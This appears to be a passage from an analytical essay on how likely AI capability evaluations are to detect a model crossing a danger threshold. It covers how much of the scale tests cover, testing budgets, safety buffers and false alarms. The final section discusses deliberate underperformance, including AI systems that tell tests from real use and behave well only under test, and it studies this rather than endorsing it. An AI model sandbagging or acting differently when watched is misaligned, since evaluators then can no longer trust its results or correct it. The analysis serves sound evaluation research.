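Dividing both sides by *F*(*y*) shows that the logarithm of *F* rises at the rate *r*(*y*). At the model's true level, *F* is 1 because the estimate can't be higher than that level, so the logarithm of *F* is 0. At the threshold, the logarithm is lower by the area under *r* between the threshold and the true level, which gives the formula above.

The formula leaves out tests below the threshold, so adding easy tests doesn't reduce the chance of missing a crossing. A model that has only just crossed the threshold will almost certainly go unnoticed, because hardly any tests fall between the threshold and the model's level. With a sensitivity of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, evaluators would miss a model at level 6 about 61 per cent of the time and a model at level 7 about 37 per cent.

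### Strong tests, weak tests and gaps

Bova and colleagues assume that danger rises by one level per time step, and they compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the results they report.

The table applies the formula to their cases. A crossing counts as missed if evaluators haven't detected it when models reach level 10. The delay is the average number of steps between a crossing and its detection, excluding missed crossings.

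| Sensitivity of the tests | Threshold | Crossings missed | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 5 | 0.005% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 throughout | 5 | 8% | 1.55 |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 5 | 9% | 0.47 |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 5 | 41% | 1.27 |
| 2 or 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 8 | 82% | 0.97 |
| 0.1 up to level 6, then 2 | 5 | 0.03% | 1.40 |
| 0.1 up to level 6, then 0.5 | 5 | 12% | 2.17 |

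Weak tests that cover the whole scale miss 8 per cent of crossings, slightly fewer than strong tests that become weak above level 6. A developer with excellent tests for today's models and almost none for stronger ones may therefore be at least as likely to miss a crossing as one with mediocre tests at every level. When the first developer does detect a crossing, though, it will usually do so sooner.

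The average delay can be misleading because it leaves out missed crossings. When the weak tests get even weaker above level 6, the average falls from 1.55 steps to 1.27 because evaluators now miss many of the crossings they would have detected late. If we count a missed crossing as undetected for all five steps up to level 10, the average rises from 1.8 steps to 2.8.

If the threshold is at level 8, evaluators miss about 82 per cent of crossings with either set of tests. The quality of the tests below level 6 makes no difference, because only the two levels above the threshold matter.

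Bova and colleagues also calculate how far the average estimate falls below a model's true level of danger. If the sensitivity is constant, the gap settles at about 1 ÷ *r*, which is half a level for the strong tests and two levels for the weak ones. If the strong tests become weak above level 6, the gap grows from 0.5 levels for a model at 6 to 3.6 for a model at 10. Evaluators would then place the most dangerous model on the scale at about 6.4, on average. Bova and colleagues call this bias positive, but their formula subtracts the true level from the estimate, so it is negative.

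#### Testing mostly beyond the threshold

Evaluators could instead put most of their effort into the more dangerous levels. If the sensitivity is 0.1 up to level 6 and 2 above it, they eventually detect nearly every crossing of a threshold at 5. But they detect it almost a full step later than if the tests were strong throughout, because models must first pass through the poorly tested levels between 5 and 6.

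They would also have little warning before the crossing. A model at level 5 would look, on average, like one at about level 1. Stronger tests just above the threshold would shorten the delay but would not give more warning before the crossing.

A gap in the middle of the scale causes a similar delay. If there are no tests between levels 4 and 7, evaluators can't detect that a model has crossed level 5 until it reaches level 7, however good the higher-level tests are. Google's hacking tests in 2025 may have had such a gap, since Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all the hard single challenges but none of the complete attacks.

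### How to divide a testing budget

Suppose evaluators can achieve an average sensitivity of 0.5 across all ten levels. If they spread it evenly, their tests miss 8 per cent of crossings of a threshold at level 5. If they put it all below the threshold, they can follow models closely up to level 5 but miss every crossing. If they put it all between levels 5 and 6, the sensitivity there is 5, and they miss only 0.7 per cent of crossings.

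In this simplified model, testing only just above the threshold is therefore the best way to detect a crossing, but it gives no lead time. Bova and colleagues add that the threshold may be too high, in which case harm could begin while evaluators are testing only for more dangerous capabilities. Developers who see no sign of danger may also speed up or spend less on tests.

Testing only slightly beyond the current frontier also fails because evaluators have to guess how dangerous the next models will be from past estimates that were probably too low. The errors accumulate, and a sudden acceleration could take models beyond the range of all the tests.

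Bova and colleagues conclude that evaluators with a fixed budget for each period should divide it between tests near the current frontier and tests for greater dangers. This is sensible, but the formula doesn't determine the split, which depends on how much an early warning is worth compared with a lower chance of a miss. They don't estimate that. Their advice supports Righetti's call for harder tests, as long as those tests don't use up the whole budget.

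The formula can also give the size of a safety buffer, a use that Bova and colleagues don't discuss. An alert threshold is simply a lower threshold, so tests between it and the capability threshold can detect that a model has passed it. For a 95 per cent chance of an alert by the time a model reaches the capability threshold, the buffer has to be

ln 20 ÷ *r* ≈ 3 ÷ *r*.

With strong tests the buffer is 1.5 levels, so the alert threshold would be at 3.5. If safeguards take one time step to build, the alert threshold would have to be at 2.5. With weak tests the buffer would be 6 levels, more than the 5 available, so no alert threshold would be low enough. Tests below the capability threshold cannot detect that a model has crossed it, but they determine how early a developer has to issue an alert.

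#### When competition cuts the budget

Bova and colleagues also simulate a market in which developers spend heavily on tests at first and then cut back under competitive pressure. The early tests remain accurate for a while, and the underestimation shrinks. Then models overtake the tests, the estimates fall far behind, and evaluators have very little chance of detecting when a model crosses the threshold. The early accuracy is dangerous because it may persuade people that they understand the risk.

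Starting late also makes testing harder, because evaluators have to build the same tests in less time and with less information about how fast the danger is growing. Bova and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring developers to scale up in smaller steps if past tests have underestimated new models and another release is close, which would allow more time for testing.

### Why nobody knows the sensitivity of real tests

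The percentages in the table describe invented tests. Bova and colleagues considered applying their formula to Apollo Research's tests for scheming and METR's tests of software skills, but found it hard to infer sensitivities from the published results. A score such as 40 per cent of tasks completed doesn't measure how likely the tests were to detect a given level of danger.

Evaluators can estimate how sensitive their tests are by running them on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this a positive control and complains that developers often build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability in them. If no model has the ability yet, evaluators may have nothing to use as a control. They therefore know least about how sensitive their tests are to abilities beyond those of current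 models, where any future crossing will happen.

The formula also assumes that the tests fail independently, which may matter more than their exact sensitivities. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a mistake in the set-up makes every test useless. Even the strong tests would then miss about 10 per cent of crossings instead of 0.005 per cent, and adding more tests with the same set-up wouldn't help. Kaur describes a milder version of this problem, in which many prompts are variations on the same few templates. If 1,000 prompts come in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide only about as much information as 290 independent prompts.

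### Adding false alarms

In Bova and colleagues' model, an extra test can only help, because tests never detect a danger that isn't there. Real tests sometimes give false alarms, and taking the highest result across several tests makes a false alarm more likely. If 20 tests for dangers beyond an AI system's ability each have an independent 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 33 per cent. Bova and colleagues worry that a developer facing a deadline will dismiss a genuine warning as a false alarm. Dismissing a warning this way would always be a mistake under their assumptions, but with real tests it would sometimes be correct.

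Kaur's calculation allows for both kinds of error. It concerns tests that try to provoke harmful answers, but the same arithmetic works for capabilities. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a test raises the alarm when the model is dangerous, and *q*₀ the chance that it does so when the model is acceptable. After *n* independent tests with no alarm,

new odds of danger = old odds × [(1 − *q*₁) ÷ (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ.

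If *q*₁ is 90 per cent and *q*₀ is 10 per cent, one clean result divides the odds that the model is dangerous by 9. If *q*₀ is 85 per cent, it divides them by only 1.5, because the test usually raises the alarm whether or not the model is dangerous. A developer that reports only how often its test catches dangerous models leaves out how often it flags safe ones, which we also need to know to interpret a clean result.

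The formula also converts Bova and colleagues' miss rates into probabilities of danger. Suppose a developer thinks its model is equally likely to be at level 10 or safely below the threshold, and its tests, which never give false alarms, find nothing above the threshold. If the tests miss 8 per cent of crossings, the probability that the model is at level 10 falls from 50 per cent to about 8 per cent. If they miss 41 per cent, it falls to 29 per cent, and if they miss 82 per cent, only to 45 per cent.

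How far the odds of danger must fall before release depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. Kaur considers a regulator who treats the unsafe release as 100 times worse. Starting from even odds, a clean result must divide the odds of danger by 100 to justify release. In Bova and colleagues' formula, this requires an area of at least 4.6 under the sensitivity curve above the threshold. The area is 10 with strong tests throughout the scale, but only 2.5 with weak tests throughout and 2.4 with strong tests that become weak above level 6.

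### Several dangers and deliberate underperformance

A single scale of danger simplifies the mathematics, but real models can be strong in one respect and weak in another. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, reports three results separately: a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects, how well it resists misuse, and how harmful its answers are when it does answer. The three have different units, so adding them up would be meaningless. Two models therefore have to be compared on each measure, and there may be no single point at which a model crosses the threshold.

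Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the greatest risks may come from combinations of abilities. Suppose a model is dangerous only if it has three abilities, and separate tests miss each one 8 per cent of the time. If the misses are independent, evaluators will fail to find the full combination about 22 per cent of the time.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to include in the mathematical model, because a test's sensitivity would then depend on the AI's own strategy. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows the difficulty with a coding assistant that is initially given a 50 per cent chance of being secretly inclined to write insecure code. If an assistant with that inclination had a fixed 1 per cent chance of misbehaving on each task, it would pass 1,000 tests only about 0.004 per cent of the time, so a clean record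 would be strong evidence that the assistant is not so inclined. But if it can tell tests from real use and behaves well in every test, a clean record leaves the probability at 50 per cent.

*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical test to distinguish deliberate underperformance from real inability. In the paper's simulations, the test can become almost useless when the safety threshold is very strict. Bova and colleagues expect deliberate underperformance to reduce the sensitivity of capability tests most at the higher levels of danger, so their estimates could stay accurate until models are already very dangerous.
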